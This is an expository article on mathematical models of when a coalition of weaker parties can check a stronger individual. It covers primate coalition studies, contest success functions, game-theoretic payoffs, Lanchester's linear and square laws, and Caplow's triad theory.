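# Formal models of when coalitions can check a stronger individual

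## What it means for a coalition to check a stronger individual

A coalition is two or more parties acting together against another. Biologists, economists, political scientists and military analysts have all built mathematical models of when a coalition of the weak succeeds against the strong. The models differ in how they define strength and in what they assume the parties want, but a small example can illustrate the main ideas. One individual has strength 5, and six others have strength 1 each. The question is whether the six can keep the one in check.

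Suppose one individual has strength 5, six others have strength 1 each, and the side with the greater total strength always wins. Five of the six can only match the stronger individual, but all six together can win. A coalition is *feasible* if it is strong enough to defeat or deter its target, so this one is feasible but needs all six members.

A coalition that is certain to win may still not be worth joining. If the strong individual holds 30 units of food and the six would share it equally, each would get 5 units. A member that expects wounds as harmful as losing 8 units does better by staying out. A coalition is *profitable* when every member does better by joining than by staying out. Adding members makes a coalition stronger but can make it less profitable. With twelve weak individuals, the share falls to 2.5 units, and any one of them could stay out without changing the result.

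A coalition is *self-enforcing* when no part of its own membership can and would turn against the rest. Once the six have removed the strong individual, any four of them outweigh the other two and could raise their own shares from 5 units to 7.5 by driving those two off. The strong individual may also act before then by offering one member 10 units to change sides, which would shift the balance from 6 against 5 in the coalition's favor to 6 against 5 in the strong individual's. The six have a good reason to hold together while their opponent is still at large, since losing a single member would end their advantage, but they no longer have that reason once they win.

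The first two terms come from primatology. In *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males*, van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel (2004) predicted that male primates would gang up on a higher-ranking male only where doing so was both profitable and feasible. Where the top male gets nearly all the matings, taking his rank would be profitable but isn't feasible, because the males below him are too weak even together. The model measures a coalition's strength by its members' current mating success, reduced to account for the difficulty of coordinating. Where matings are spread more evenly, the lower males are strong enough, but a higher rank is no longer worth the effort of winning it. Van Schaik and colleagues treated the work of keeping allies together as one more drawback of joining. Game theorists treat it as a separate problem, because a coalition that wins easily and benefits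 all its members can still break up over how to divide the gains.

### Strength ratio, coalition size and threshold

The strength ratio, R, is the strength of the strongest individual divided by that of one ordinary coalition member. The coalition size, n, is the number of weaker parties who act together. In the opening case, R is 5 and n is 6. The threshold, R*, is the largest strength ratio at which a coalition of a given size can still check the individual. If strengths simply add up, R* equals n, apart from how ties are counted, so six members can check an individual up to six times as strong as any one of them. Other rules for combining strength give very different thresholds. Under the square law, by which a group's strength grows with the square of its numbers, the threshold for six members would be 36.

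"Checking" covers several outcomes. The coalition may defeat the individual by killing it, driving it out or taking its place. It may deter the individual from trying anything, or it may only take a share. *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males* (Pandit and van Schaik, 2003) studies this last and mildest kind, for which savanna baboons are the best-known example. Several lower-ranking males together contest a high-ranking male's access to a fertile female. Ranks stay the same afterwards, but the top male fathers fewer of the young. A coalition may achieve this even if it is too weak or too poorly rewarded to depose an individual, so a threshold for checking needs to specify which outcome it applies to.

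The choice of what to measure as strength also matters. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, uses resource-holding potential, the biologists' term for an animal's ability to win fights. Pandit and van Schaik instead use mating success, arguing that motivation matters more than muscle and that an animal with more to gain will fight harder. Economists usually use effort or money spent. Using any of these measures requires the strong assumption that the members' strengths can be added together and the sum compared with the target's. This is probably reasonable for lifting, since two people who can each lift 50 kilograms can lift about 100 together, but not for chess, since two moderate players working together do not play as well as a good one.

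### Why students of human evolution asked the question

Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas live in marked dominance hierarchies, in which high-ranking animals do better at the expense of the rest. Human foragers in small mobile bands mostly had no such dominant individuals. Christopher Boehm, a cultural anthropologist who also studied wild chimpanzees, attributed this difference to coalitions. Boehm (1999) writes in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that in egalitarian societies "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong". Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the ranking remains but the rank and file are on top. They watch for bullies, over-ambitious leaders and men who take more than their share, and they respond with ridicule, ostracism and, at the extreme, execution. The P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reprints passages from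 Boehm's 1993 article, which cites a report that !Kung communities in southern Africa may execute "extremely aggressive men", and another that Aborigines in parts of Arnhem Land killed men who tried to dominate them. Boehm writes that the threat is usually enough.

Apes form coalitions too. Male chimpanzees rely on allies to reach and keep the top rank, as Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019) note in *Zoon politikon*, and lower-ranking males sometimes combine to stop those above them from taking too much. Yet ape coalitions rarely reduce inequality in the group as a whole, according to Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*. The ability to form coalitions therefore cannot fully explain the contrast between humans and other apes, so researchers have looked for other changes in the human line. Gintis and colleagues attribute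 much of the difference to lethal weapons. The primatologist Richard Wrangham, whose argument Ihara summarises, points to language, which lets conspirators plan a killing. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest a general growth in cognitive abilities.

These explanations involve different quantities. A spear lets a weak man kill a strong one, which lowers R. Language helps more people gather for the same purpose, which raises n. It may also reduce the risk to each of them, since they can agree to wait until the victim is asleep. A formal model makes it possible to ask how much either quantity would have to change before a chimpanzee-like hierarchy broke down.

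### Contest success functions

Real fights do not always go to the stronger side. A contest success function is a formula that turns the strengths of the two sides into each side's chance of winning. The most common is the ratio form:

chance that A wins = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The six, with total strength 6, therefore have a 6/11 chance, or about 55%, of beating the individual of strength 5. One of them alone would have a 1/6 chance, or about 17%.

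Several different sets of assumptions lead to this formula, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show in *Contest Functions*, a review of the forms that economists use. In one derivation, each side's performance is its strength multiplied by its luck, and the better performance wins. If luck follows an exponential distribution, with many poor draws and a few very good ones, the result is exactly the ratio form. A more general version raises each side's strength to a power μ before dividing. When μ is close to zero, each side's chance is close to 50%. As μ grows, the stronger side wins more often, and in the limit it always wins, as in the opening case. A coalition with strength 6 against 5 has a 55% chance of winning when μ is 1, 71% when μ is 5 and 86% when μ is 10.

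With a function of this kind there is no sharp point at which the coalition stops being able to win. There is only a point at which its chance drops below some level q that one has decided to require. Solving the general ratio form for that point gives

R* = n × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/μ)

An estimate of R* is of little use unless it specifies the required chance of winning, q, and how much luck affects the contest, which depends on μ. When q is one half, R* is again equal to n, whatever the value of μ. A coalition that requires a higher chance can check only a much weaker individual. If q is nine in ten and μ is 1, the threshold for six members is only 0.67, because luck matters so much that six individuals beat even one of their own kind only six times in seven. If μ is 4, the threshold is about 3.5.

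Jia and colleagues also describe a logistic contest success function, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths rather than their ratio. When its own μ is 1, this function gives the six a 73% chance of winning. Doubling everyone's strength, to 12 against 10, leaves the ratio unchanged but raises that chance to 88%. Predicting who will win such contests therefore requires the absolute strengths as well as R.

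### Games, payoffs and equilibria

The models use game theory to predict whether anyone will fight, because the chance of winning alone does not determine this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, the strategies open to each, and their payoff functions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, usually counted in offspring by biologists and in money by economists. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

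In Ihara's three-player games, a member of a winning coalition gains a benefit b, a member of a losing one bears a cost c, and an individual who stays out gets nothing. Whether joining is worthwhile then depends on the cost-to-benefit ratio, k = c/b. The same calculation works for six players. Joining is worthwhile if the expected benefit, 6b/11, exceeds the expected cost, 5c/11, which means that k must be below 1.2.

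That figure holds if every winner enjoys the full benefit, as when the prize is a rise in status. If the six have to divide a single prize equally, k must be below 0.2. When the group gets rid of a bully, everyone enjoys the full benefit, including those who did not fight. A potential member then compares joining with leaving the fight to the other five, who have a 50% chance of winning without help. Joining raises that chance only to 55%, and is worthwhile only if k is below 0.1. The six are equally strong in all these cases, but the highest k at which they will fight varies by a factor of twelve.

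The same calculation applies to the strong individual, who gains from attacking a united coalition only if R × b exceeds n × c. The coalition therefore deters any individual whose strength ratio is below k × n, where k is now the target's own cost-to-benefit ratio. If the strong individual would lose twice as much from defeat as they would gain from victory, six members can deter an opponent of strength up to 12, even though they would beat an opponent of strength 12 only one time in three. This depends on the opponent believing that they would fight. It also fits Boehm's remark about threats, since a man who risks execution to boss his neighbours about has a very high k.

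A coalition that is both feasible and profitable may still never form. Suppose k is 0.5, and each member who joins gets the full benefit while those who stay out get nothing. Once all six have joined, none of them gains by leaving. But if nobody has joined, nobody gains by going first, because one or two individuals would lose on average and it takes three to make the attempt worthwhile. Both situations are equilibria, and without a signal a group can stay indefinitely in the one where nobody joins. An equilibrium in this sense also doesn't guarantee that a coalition will last, because the definition considers only one player changing course at a time. A coalition has to be self-enforcing to rule out joint moves, such as the four turning on the other two.

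### Kinds of evidence

Equations like these give exact thresholds, but their results can be sensitive to detail. Ihara compares two earlier games among three unequal individuals. Both assumed perfectly informed and rational players, but they gave different predictions about who would side with whom. Simulations can handle larger groups and less calculating members. For example, Gavrilets and colleagues simulated quarrels among individuals who had random fighting abilities and remembered who had helped them. Alliances appeared quite suddenly as conditions changed, though this result still depends on the rules that the programmers chose.

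Field and battle data come from real conflicts, with injuries and deaths. One field study in a table compiled by Ihara recorded 1,188 coalitions among male bonnet macaques, and all the partners ranked below their target in only 159 of them. Such counts are hard to interpret, because coalitions of the weak might be rare either because they would lose or because winning would not be worth the fight. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by fixing the strengths and prizes in advance, but the participants risk little more than an afternoon's earnings. Contests of skill between many weaker players and one stronger player provide plentiful results and good measures of individual ability. They test only whether a coalition can win, since nobody gets hurt and there are usually no spoils to divide, but they are probably the closest analogue for a stronger party whose advantage is skill, such as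 a highly capable AI.

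## How numbers trade against individual strength in a fight

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, developed both the square law and the linear law, under which strengths simply add up. Early in the First World War, he wanted to explain why armies and fleets should concentrate their forces. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, Lanchester (1916) began by contrasting old weapons with new ones. A man with a sword fights whoever stands in front of him, so a general who sends twice as many swordsmen to one part of the field still gets only about as many into action as the enemy has there. A man with a rifle can fire at anyone he can see, so a whole company can fire at the same target, which makes extra men worth more to riflemen than to swordsmen.

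### The linear law

Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, derive both laws from the rates at which two forces lose fighters. Call the sizes of the forces m and n, and their sizes at the start m₀ and n₀. Each fighter on the m side kills opponents at a rate αₘ, and each fighter on the n side kills them at a rate αₙ. In a line of one-to-one duels, the same number of fighters, L, is in action on both sides at any moment, and everyone else waits for a place. The losses are then

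dm/dt = −αₙ × L

dn/dt = −αₘ × L

Dividing one equation by the other removes L and leaves a fixed rate of exchange, αₙ/αₘ. If the fighters on one side are twice as good, that side kills two opponents for every member it loses, however many people are waiting behind the line. Adding up the losses from the start of the fight gives

αₘ(m₀ − m) = αₙ(n₀ − n)

The m side wins if αₘm₀ is greater than αₙn₀. If the m side is a single individual, m₀ is 1, and he wins only if his strength ratio R = αₘ/αₙ is greater than the number of his opponents. The threshold R* is therefore n.

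The same law applies when both sides fire blindly into an area they know the enemy occupies. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a set of lecture notes, works through this case. The number of hits depends on both the number of shooters and the number of targets in the area, so the two sides lose αₙmn and αₘmn fighters per unit of time. The factor mn cancels, as L did. As a force shrinks, more of the shots aimed at its position hit empty ground, which offsets the enemy's advantage in numbers.

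### The square law

Now suppose that everyone can attack at once and pick a target. Each side then loses fighters in proportion to the number of its opponents:

dm/dt = −αₙ × n

dn/dt = −αₘ × m

Dividing and rearranging gives αₘ m dm = αₙ n dn, and adding up from the start of the fight gives

αₘ(m₀² − m²) = αₙ(n₀² − n²)

When all the fighters can attack at once, side m wins if αₘm₀² is greater than αₙn₀², where αₘ and αₙ are the strengths of each side's individual fighters and m₀ and n₀ are the starting numbers. A lone individual must therefore be more than n₀² times as strong as each opponent. Against 25 opponents, he must be more than 625 times as strong as each of them if they attack together, but only more than 25 times as strong if they attack one at a time.

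A larger force deals more damage and also spreads the damage it receives over more people. Lanchester illustrated this with a machine-gunner who could do as much damage as sixteen riflemen. It takes 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, not the roughly 63 that dividing by sixteen would give. When 250 gunners face 1,000 riflemen, each gunner draws the fire of four men, so he lasts a quarter as long as he would against one and does the work of only four riflemen before he dies.

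The larger side's advantage grows as the fight goes on. Johnson and MacKay consider 100 fighters who face 100 equally skilled opponents in two batches of 50. The 100 lose 13 in beating the first batch and finish with 71 alive. In a series of duels, splitting the enemy would gain them nothing, and both forces would be wiped out. A small advantage in numbers can also outweigh a larger one in skill. A force with 20% more members beats one whose members are 30% better, because the ratio of numbers is squared, and 1.2 squared is 1.44, which is more than 1.3.

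Which law applies depends on who can reach whom. Johnson and MacKay describe two attacks that the Sioux leader Crazy Horse led against American soldiers. In 1866, about 2,000 Sioux surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed them all. In 1867, about 1,000 attacked roughly 30 men behind a ring of wagons, and the final assault came up a narrow ravine. The warriors in front blocked the arrows of those behind, several rifles could fire at each man who reached the front, and the attack failed. The defenders in 1867 also had new breech-loading rifles, so the ravine may only partly explain the defeat.

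Fighters can sometimes choose conditions that determine which law applies. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each worth 16 riflemen, facing 1,200 riflemen at long range, where both sides can only fire into an area. The gunners are together worth 1,600 riflemen and should win. If the riflemen rush forward until they can aim at individual gunners, they win even if they lose half their number on the way, because 600² (360,000) is more than twice 16 × 100² (160,000). A coalition therefore does better against a stronger opponent on open ground than in a doorway. Johnson and MacKay point out that members of an outnumbered group can stand back to back, but a lone victim cannot. Gang attacks on one individual should thus follow the square law more closely than most battles do, at least until the attackers get in each other's way.

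### One individual against many

The square law treats a force as a quantity that shrinks smoothly, so a lone fighter who has taken half the damage he can bear strikes half as often. It may be more realistic to assume that he fights at full power until he falls. Let H be his endurance, the total damage he can take, let a be the rate at which he removes opponents, and let b be the rate at which each opponent still standing damages him.

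After time t, n − at opponents remain, and he needs a time of n/a to remove them all. On average n/2 of them are standing during that time, so the total damage they do is

b × (n/2) × (n/a) = (b/a) × n²/2

The coalition wins if this exceeds H, which is the same as saying that

n² > 2aH/b

Twenty-five attackers do 312.5 units of damage, where one unit is b/a. They beat any individual for whom aH/b is below 312.5.

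The quantity aH/b compares the individual's strength with an ordinary member's. If endurance is measured in units of the damage an ordinary member can take, b is also the rate at which one ordinary member would remove another. Then a/b is how many times as fast as an ordinary member the individual removes opponents, and H is how many times as much damage he can take. Someone with ordinary endurance who removes opponents 312 times as fast as an ordinary member would just lose to 25 of them. So would someone with only 17 times an ordinary member's speed and 17 times the endurance.

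The threshold of 312.5 is half the 625 that the square law gives, entirely because the individual now keeps his full power while wounded. This calculation still treats the coalition as a quantity that shrinks smoothly, but one can also count its members one at a time. Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018), in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, derive the exact condition for one fighter to beat an alliance of all the others when each fights at constant power until death. If the coalition has 25 identical members, all 25 attack until the first falls, then 24 attack until the second falls, and so on. The total damage is n(n + 1)/2 units for n members, or 325 for 25. The smooth calculation is therefore about 4% too low for a coalition of 25, and too low by a factor of two for a single opponent.

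### Crowding

Twenty-five people cannot all hit one person at the same time. Johnson and MacKay suggest that in unarmed fighting only three or four attackers can reach one victim at once. Ants seem to face a similar limit. In *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* (2014), Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues staged fights between two ant species in small dishes and found that the largest clusters contained four ants, three of them attacking the fourth.

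Let q now stand for the number of attackers who can reach the individual at once, rather than for a required chance of winning as it did earlier. While more than q opponents remain, they do damage at a constant rate of bq, because each one who falls is replaced from behind. This lasts for a time of (n − q)/a and contributes q(n − q) units of damage. The last q opponents have no replacements, and they contribute q²/2 units, just as a coalition of that size would in the open. The coalition wins when the sum of the two is large enough:

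qn − q²/2 > aH/b

With 25 attackers and room for only three at a time, the total is 70.5 units, less than a quarter of what it would be if all of them could attack at once. Members who cannot reach the target prolong the attack without adding to its force. A twenty-sixth member would add 25.5 units if everyone could attack at once, but only 3 if there were room for three. If only one can attack at a time, the fight becomes a series of duels, and an exact count gives a total of n, as in the linear law. Crowding therefore turns a square-law fight into a linear one in which each extra member adds q units, where q is the number who can attack at once.

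Weapons that work at a distance raise q. If ten of the 25 could throw spears at once, the total would rise from 70.5 to 200. Thrown spears therefore lower R and also let more of the weak take part. Simultaneous attacks may also be more effective than the same attacks made separately. Johnson and MacKay cite a report that among the Mae Enga of New Guinea an alert man can dodge a single arrow shot from more than a few dozen yards away, so the danger comes from many arrows in the air together.

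A crowd can also help the individual by giving him more targets. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay 2006) considers a few very effective fighters facing a huge number of weak ones. The few kill faster when the crowd is denser because they find targets more easily, while the many cannot make full use of their numbers. Such a fight can follow the linear law, at least in its early stages, even though fighters on both sides aim at individual opponents.

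In practice the limit is unlikely to be as sharp as a fixed q. A third attacker may help less than the second did, and a tenth may hardly help at all. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, represent this with a curve borrowed from enzyme chemistry. If r is the ratio of attackers to defenders, the death rate of each defender is proportional to the attackers' ability multiplied by

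g(r) = Kr/(A + r)

Here K is the maximum value of g, and A is the ratio at which g equals K/2. When A is 3, attackers who outnumber their opponents three to one kill at half the maximum rate.

Two sides are evenly matched when both lose the same fraction of their strength per unit of time, because the ratio between them then never changes. For one individual against n this means that R × g(1/n) = g(n), and solving for R gives

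R* = n(An + 1)/(n + A)

For 25 members and A = 3, the threshold is about 68. This is close to the 70.5 for a crowd with room for three, because each extra member of a big coalition raises the threshold by about A. A = 1 gives the linear law, and a very large A gives the square law.

### Skill that protects its owner

In Lanchester's two laws, a fighter's ability affects only how fast he kills. This assumption suits riflemen, because a good shot is no harder to hit than a bad one and can protect himself only by killing his enemies first. But in hand-to-hand fighting, the strength and skill that help a fighter injure others usually also help him avoid or withstand injury.

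Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons therefore give each side's losses a more general form, with an exponent θ for numbers and an exponent λ for individual ability. For the m side it is

dm/dt = −(αₙ / αₘ^(λ−1)) × m^(2−θ) × n

and the n side's losses follow the same formula with m and n exchanged. If θ is 2 and λ is 1, the additional factors disappear and the square law remains. If λ is greater than 1, a side loses fewer fighters when its own fighters are better. At λ = 2 their ability protects them as much as the enemy's ability endangers them.

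The exponent θ depends on whether a side's own size affects its losses. Ten archers may hit as many people per minute in a crowd of 40 as in a crowd of 100, because either crowd gives them plenty to shoot at. Ants have to meet before they can fight, so a larger group has more encounters and more losses. This dependence lowers θ below 2, and θ reaches 1 when the two groups' sizes affect losses equally.

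*Fights Among Ants and Other Social Animals*, which restates the model, gives the condition for a smaller side to win. Its members' advantage in ability must exceed their disadvantage in numbers raised to the power θ/λ. For one individual against n opponents the threshold is therefore

R* = n^(θ/λ)

A coalition of 25 has a threshold of 625 under the square law (θ = 2, λ = 1), 25 under the linear law (θ = 1, λ = 1), and only 5 when θ is 1 and λ is 2. In that last case, an individual five times as strong as each of his opponents kills five times as fast as each of them does and takes wounds at a fifth of the usual rate. These two advantages multiply, so he can expect to defeat 25 opponents before they kill him. The advantages also multiply in the calculation with endurance, where an individual who is 17 times as good in both attack and endurance can match about as many people as one who is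 312 times as good in attack alone.

Protection can cancel the whole advantage of attacking together. If θ and λ are both 2, 25 people who can all strike at once can check an individual no more than 25 times as strong as one of them. Recruiting more members also becomes less effective. When θ is 1 and λ is 2, a coalition must grow from 25 to 100 members to raise its threshold from 5 to 10. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons expect that, for most social animals, numbers matter less and individual ability matters more than Lanchester's square law implies.

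The table compares the rules for a coalition of six and a coalition of 25. In the two rows where the individual keeps his full power, the threshold is a limit on aH/b.

| Rule | Threshold | 6 members | 25 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | n² | 36 | 625 |
| Individual keeps full power, all can attack | n²/2 | 18 | 312.5 |
| Individual keeps full power, three can attack | 3n − 4.5 | 13.5 | 70.5 |
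| Diminishing returns, A = 3 | n(3n + 1)/(n + 3) | 12.7 | 67.9 |
| Linear law | n | 6 | 25 |
| Diminishing returns, A = 3, with protective skill (λ = 2) | square root of the diminishing-returns figure | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| One-to-one fighting with protective skill (θ = 1, λ = 2) | √n | 2.4 | 5 |

The highest threshold is about 15 times the lowest for six members and 125 times the lowest for 25 members. A coalition's size is therefore of little use in predicting whom it can check unless one also knows how many members can act at once and whether the individual's advantage protects him.

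### What each attacker risks

The same equations give each member's chance of dying, which helps to determine whether a feasible coalition is also profitable. Suppose that a force outnumbers equally good opponents by f to 1 and fights until all of them are dead. Under the linear law both sides lose the same number of people, so each attacker's risk of death is 1/f. Under the square law the number of survivors is the square root of m₀² − n₀², and the risk is

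1 − √(1 − 1/f²)

which is close to 1/(2f²) when f is 2 or more. Johnson and MacKay work this out for a force that outnumbers its opponents three to one. Each attacker has a 1 in 3 chance of dying under the linear law and about a 1 in 18 chance under the square law. At ten to one, the risks are 1 in 10 and about 1 in 200.

Under the linear law, adding attackers spreads a fixed number of deaths over more people. Thirty attackers lose ten people in killing ten opponents, and so do a hundred attackers. Under the square law, total deaths fall as attackers are added. Thirty attackers expect to lose fewer than two people, and a hundred expect to lose about half a person. Each new member makes the fight safer for the existing members and makes victory more likely. Unlike the fixed penalty for losing in Ihara's games, the expected harm to each member here falls as the coalition grows. Joining therefore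 becomes more attractive with each new member, but the first few still have to join when the risk is highest.

Johnson and MacKay think this low risk helps to explain why people and chimpanzees take part in lethal raids when each could stay at home and let others face the danger. *Human uniqueness-self-interest and social cooperation* (2008) presents a related game-theoretic analysis of coercion in general, in which animals that can threaten each other at little risk to themselves gain immediately from joint coercion, even if they are unrelated. On this account, only humans have had such low-risk means of violence.

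Crowding may reduce a coalition's willingness to fight more than it reduces its strength. An individual for whom aH/b is 50 is roughly seven times as good as an ordinary person in both attack and endurance. Twenty-five people can defeat him whether all of them can reach him at once or only three can. If all can, they lose about two members, and each runs a risk of about 8%. If only three can, they lose about 17, and the average risk is 67%. The risk is also very unequal, because those at the front are in danger from the beginning and those at the back may never have to fight. Johnson and MacKay remark that an unarmed crowd is unlikely to rush a few soldiers with rifles, since each person can see how dangerous it would be to go first.

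These figures assume that every successful attack permanently removes an opponent. In a fight with fists or teeth, a person can take many blows before collapsing. Johnson and MacKay suggest that the unit in the equations should then be a blow or an injury rather than a life. If the individual's blows are spread across many attackers, all of them may be bruised without any of them dying.

### Assumptions behind the thresholds

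All these results depend on strong assumptions, and there is little evidence that real battles follow the square law. Some of the assumptions can be relaxed with a short calculation.

Real coalitions contain stronger and weaker people, whereas the simplest form of the square law assumes equal members. MacKay shows that under the square law, a mixed coalition's strength is its members' average effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. If 25 fighters bring along 25 people who do no damage, the average effectiveness halves but the square of the number quadruples, so the coalition becomes twice as strong. The harmless members help by drawing half of the individual's attacks, which works only if he picks his targets at random. Kress and colleagues prove that his best policy is to concentrate on one kind of opponent at a time, giving priority to those who are both dangerous to him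 and quick to kill. He would therefore leave the harmless members until last, and they would not affect the result.

The equations describe a fight to the death. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* reports that the modeller Joshua Epstein objected to this and to the lack of any allowance for crowding. Suppose that 25 attackers will run away once five of them have fallen. In the open, they do 112.5 units of damage before they run, compared with 312.5 if they fight to the death. If only three can attack at a time, they do 15 units rather than 70.5. A strong individual may therefore be able to hold off a coalition that could have killed him. He may also run away, and animals that can judge the likely outcome in advance often withdraw before anyone is hurt. Researchers still use such models despite Epstein's objections, as in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*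 (2026).

The models assume that both sides start fighting at the same moment. Suppose instead that 25 people surprise an individual, and each does one unit of damage in the time he would need to remove one of them. If they can attack freely for as long as he would need to remove ten, they do 250 units of damage before he strikes back, or 30 if only three can reach him. Johnson and MacKay retell an explorer's account of a 1771 raid in northern Canada, in which Dene warriors attacked an Inuit camp at about one in the morning and killed everyone in it without losing a man. Surprise can also help the smaller side. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* gives an example in which ten hidden ambushers have a thousandfold advantage in effectiveness over a hundred people who can only fire into the area where the ambushers are hiding. The ambushers kill all hundred and lose five.

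The model assumes no reinforcement or recovery, so numbers and endurance can only fall. Without this assumption, a coalition that replaced every member it lost would eventually wear down any individual who could not recover. An individual who healed faster than his attackers could hurt him would never lose, and a strong party able to copy itself would no longer be a single individual.

Lanchester's equations describe averages, and he warned that the square law does not hold strictly when few fighters are left. Luck therefore matters a great deal when one side is a single person. Suppose an individual is R times as strong as each of 25 opponents and fights them in separate duels, starting each one fresh. Suppose also that he wins each duel with probability R/(R + 1), as in the ratio form of the contest success function. The linear law puts the threshold at R = 25, but at that ratio he would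 win all 25 duels only about 38% of the time. He would need a ratio of about 36 to have an even chance. The coalition would have a 90% chance of winning only if he were at most about ten times as strong as one of its members.

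## When two weaker parties side against the strongest of three

Lanchester's equations assume that two sides have already formed, so they don't model how individuals decide whether to fight or which side to join. Choosing a side requires at least three individuals. When two of them fight, the third can help the weaker, help the stronger or stay out, and this choice often decides the outcome.

Suppose three individuals have strengths of 3, 2 and 2, and the stronger side always wins. The two weaker ones together beat the strongest by 4 to 3, but either of them could instead join the strongest and win by 5 to 2. All three pairs are therefore feasible, and all three may be profitable. A weaker individual deciding whether to oppose the strongest also has to consider what he could get by joining him.

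### Caplow's triads

Much of the research on coalitions in sociology and psychology grew out of the sociologist Theodore Caplow's *A theory of coalitions in the triad* (1956). *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) lists and formalizes Caplow's assumptions. He assumed that a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, that a stronger individual can control a weaker one, and that everyone wants to control as many of the others as possible. In his model, the members of a winning pair control the outsider, and the stronger of the two also controls the weaker. Caplow also assumed that a strong individual who tried to force a weaker one into a bad alliance would provoke a better alliance against himself.

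Caplow worked out predictions for eight kinds of triad. The table gives an example of each, using strengths from Shenoy's restatement.

| Strengths of A, B and C | Predicted coalition |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Any two |
| 3, 2, 2 | B and C |
| 1, 2, 2 | A with either B or C |
| 3, 1, 1 | None |
| 4, 3, 2 | C with either A or B |
| 4, 2, 1 | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | A with either B or C |
| 2, 1, 1 | A with either B or C |

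If A has a strength of 3 and B and C each have 2, B could join A to control C, but A would then control B. If B joins C instead, they control A together and neither controls the other. C is in the same position, so B and C unite. If the strengths are 4, 3 and 2, B still prefers C to A, but C will have a stronger partner either way, and Caplow left open which one C would choose. If A can win over C, he may therefore escape a coalition that could beat him.

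When A is exactly as strong as B and C together, they can block him but not control him, so B and C each do better by partnering with A. When A is stronger than both together, he doesn't need a partner, and no coalition forms. The threshold R* for two weak individuals of equal strength is therefore 2, as under the linear law. Experimenters have tested such predictions in laboratory games, but the theory leaves out luck, injuries and any prize other than control.

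### Seeking help without knowing the others

In Caplow's model, individuals know how strong everyone is. *Coalition formation* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) models animals that know only their own strength. Each of three animals has a random strength and an inherited threshold. An animal whose strength is below its threshold looks for an ally, and any other animal fights alone. If exactly two look for allies, they fight the third together and share the resource equally if they win. If all three do, they split it three ways without fighting. If one or none does, each animal fights for itself. Looking for an ally and fighting both reduce an animal's net gain.

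A threshold is evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population has it, no animal with a different threshold can do better. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt found three kinds of stable outcome:

- Every animal fights alone. This is stable if looking for an ally costs more than a certain amount.
- All three animals share the resource. This is stable if looking for an ally costs less than a second critical amount.
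- Only the weaker animals look for allies. Two can then fight against one, which never happens in the other two outcomes.

In the third outcome, both allies are below the threshold and their opponent is above it, so the allies are always the two weakest. But such a pair often fails to form. If a fraction p of animals is below the threshold and the three strengths are independent, the chance that exactly two look for allies is 3p²(1 − p). This chance peaks at 4/9, when two thirds of animals are below the threshold. If only one of the three looks for an ally, it finds none, even if one of the others is only slightly above the threshold.

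Two weaker animals are more likely to ally against the strongest when strengths vary widely, when dominating opponents brings a large benefit, and when allies are weaker together than the sum of their strengths. The last condition seems surprising, because weak alliances win less often. It may matter because powerful alliances would make even strong animals afraid to stand alone. They would look for allies too, and all three would share.

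### Three ways of sharing the prize

Ihara's three models make the third party's choice explicit. Call the strongest individual X, the next Y and the weakest Z, with strengths x, y and z. Two of them, chosen at random, come into conflict. The third knows everyone's strength and either helps one side or stays out, which earns nothing. If H helps F against G, and their strengths are h, f and g, the pair wins with probability

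s(f + h) / (s(f + h) + g)

Here s is the synergy coefficient, the ratio of allies' joint strength to the sum of their separate strengths. If s is 1, strengths add. If s is 2, two individuals of strength 1 fight like one of strength 4, as under the square law. For the same pair, s would be about 0.7 if fighting were one-to-one and each fighter's skill protected it. Ihara suggests that animals could raise s by communicating well, sharing intentions or dividing the work of fighting.

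The models differ in what winning allies receive. In Model 1, each ally gets the full benefit b, as when both rise in status. In Model 2, they split a single prize equally. In Model 3, they divide it in proportion to their strengths, as they might if they bargained or competed over it. As before, each loser bears a cost c, and k is c/b.

Suppose X has strength 2.5, Y and Z each have strength 1, s = 2 and k = 0.2. If X and Y are fighting, Z can help Y, with a 62% chance of winning, or X, with an 88% chance. The table gives Z's expected payoff as a fraction of b.

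| What winning allies receive | Z helps Y | Z helps X |
|---|---|---|
| The full benefit each (Model 1) | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Half the prize each (Model 2) | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Shares in proportion to strength (Model 3) | 0.231 | 0.225 |

In Models 1 and 2, a strong partner improves Y's or Z's chance of winning and takes no more of the prize than a weak one would. *Revolutionary* coalitions, in which Y and Z act against X, are therefore impossible, whatever the strengths and costs. The only possible coalitions are *conservative* ones, in which X and Y act against Z, and *bridging* ones, in which Z helps X against Y. Male primates do ally against weaker animals more often than against stronger ones, though this varies a good deal between species and even between groups.

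In Model 3, a stronger ally takes a larger share of the prize. Z would get two sevenths by allying with X, who would take the rest, but half by allying with Y. Z therefore chooses Y, accepting a lower chance of winning in return for the larger share. Of the three rules, only the one that gives more to the strong leads the weak to unite, because a weak ally's only advantage is that he takes less, and an equal division removes it.

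### How strong the strongest can be

The conditions for a revolutionary coalition follow from comparing Z's two payoffs in Model 3. If Z helps Y, he wins with probability s(y + z)/(s(y + z) + x) and receives z/(y + z) of the prize. The factor y + z cancels, and his expected payoff after subtracting the cost of losing is

(szb − cx) / (s(y + z) + x)

If he helps X instead, it is

(szb − cy) / (s(x + z) + y)

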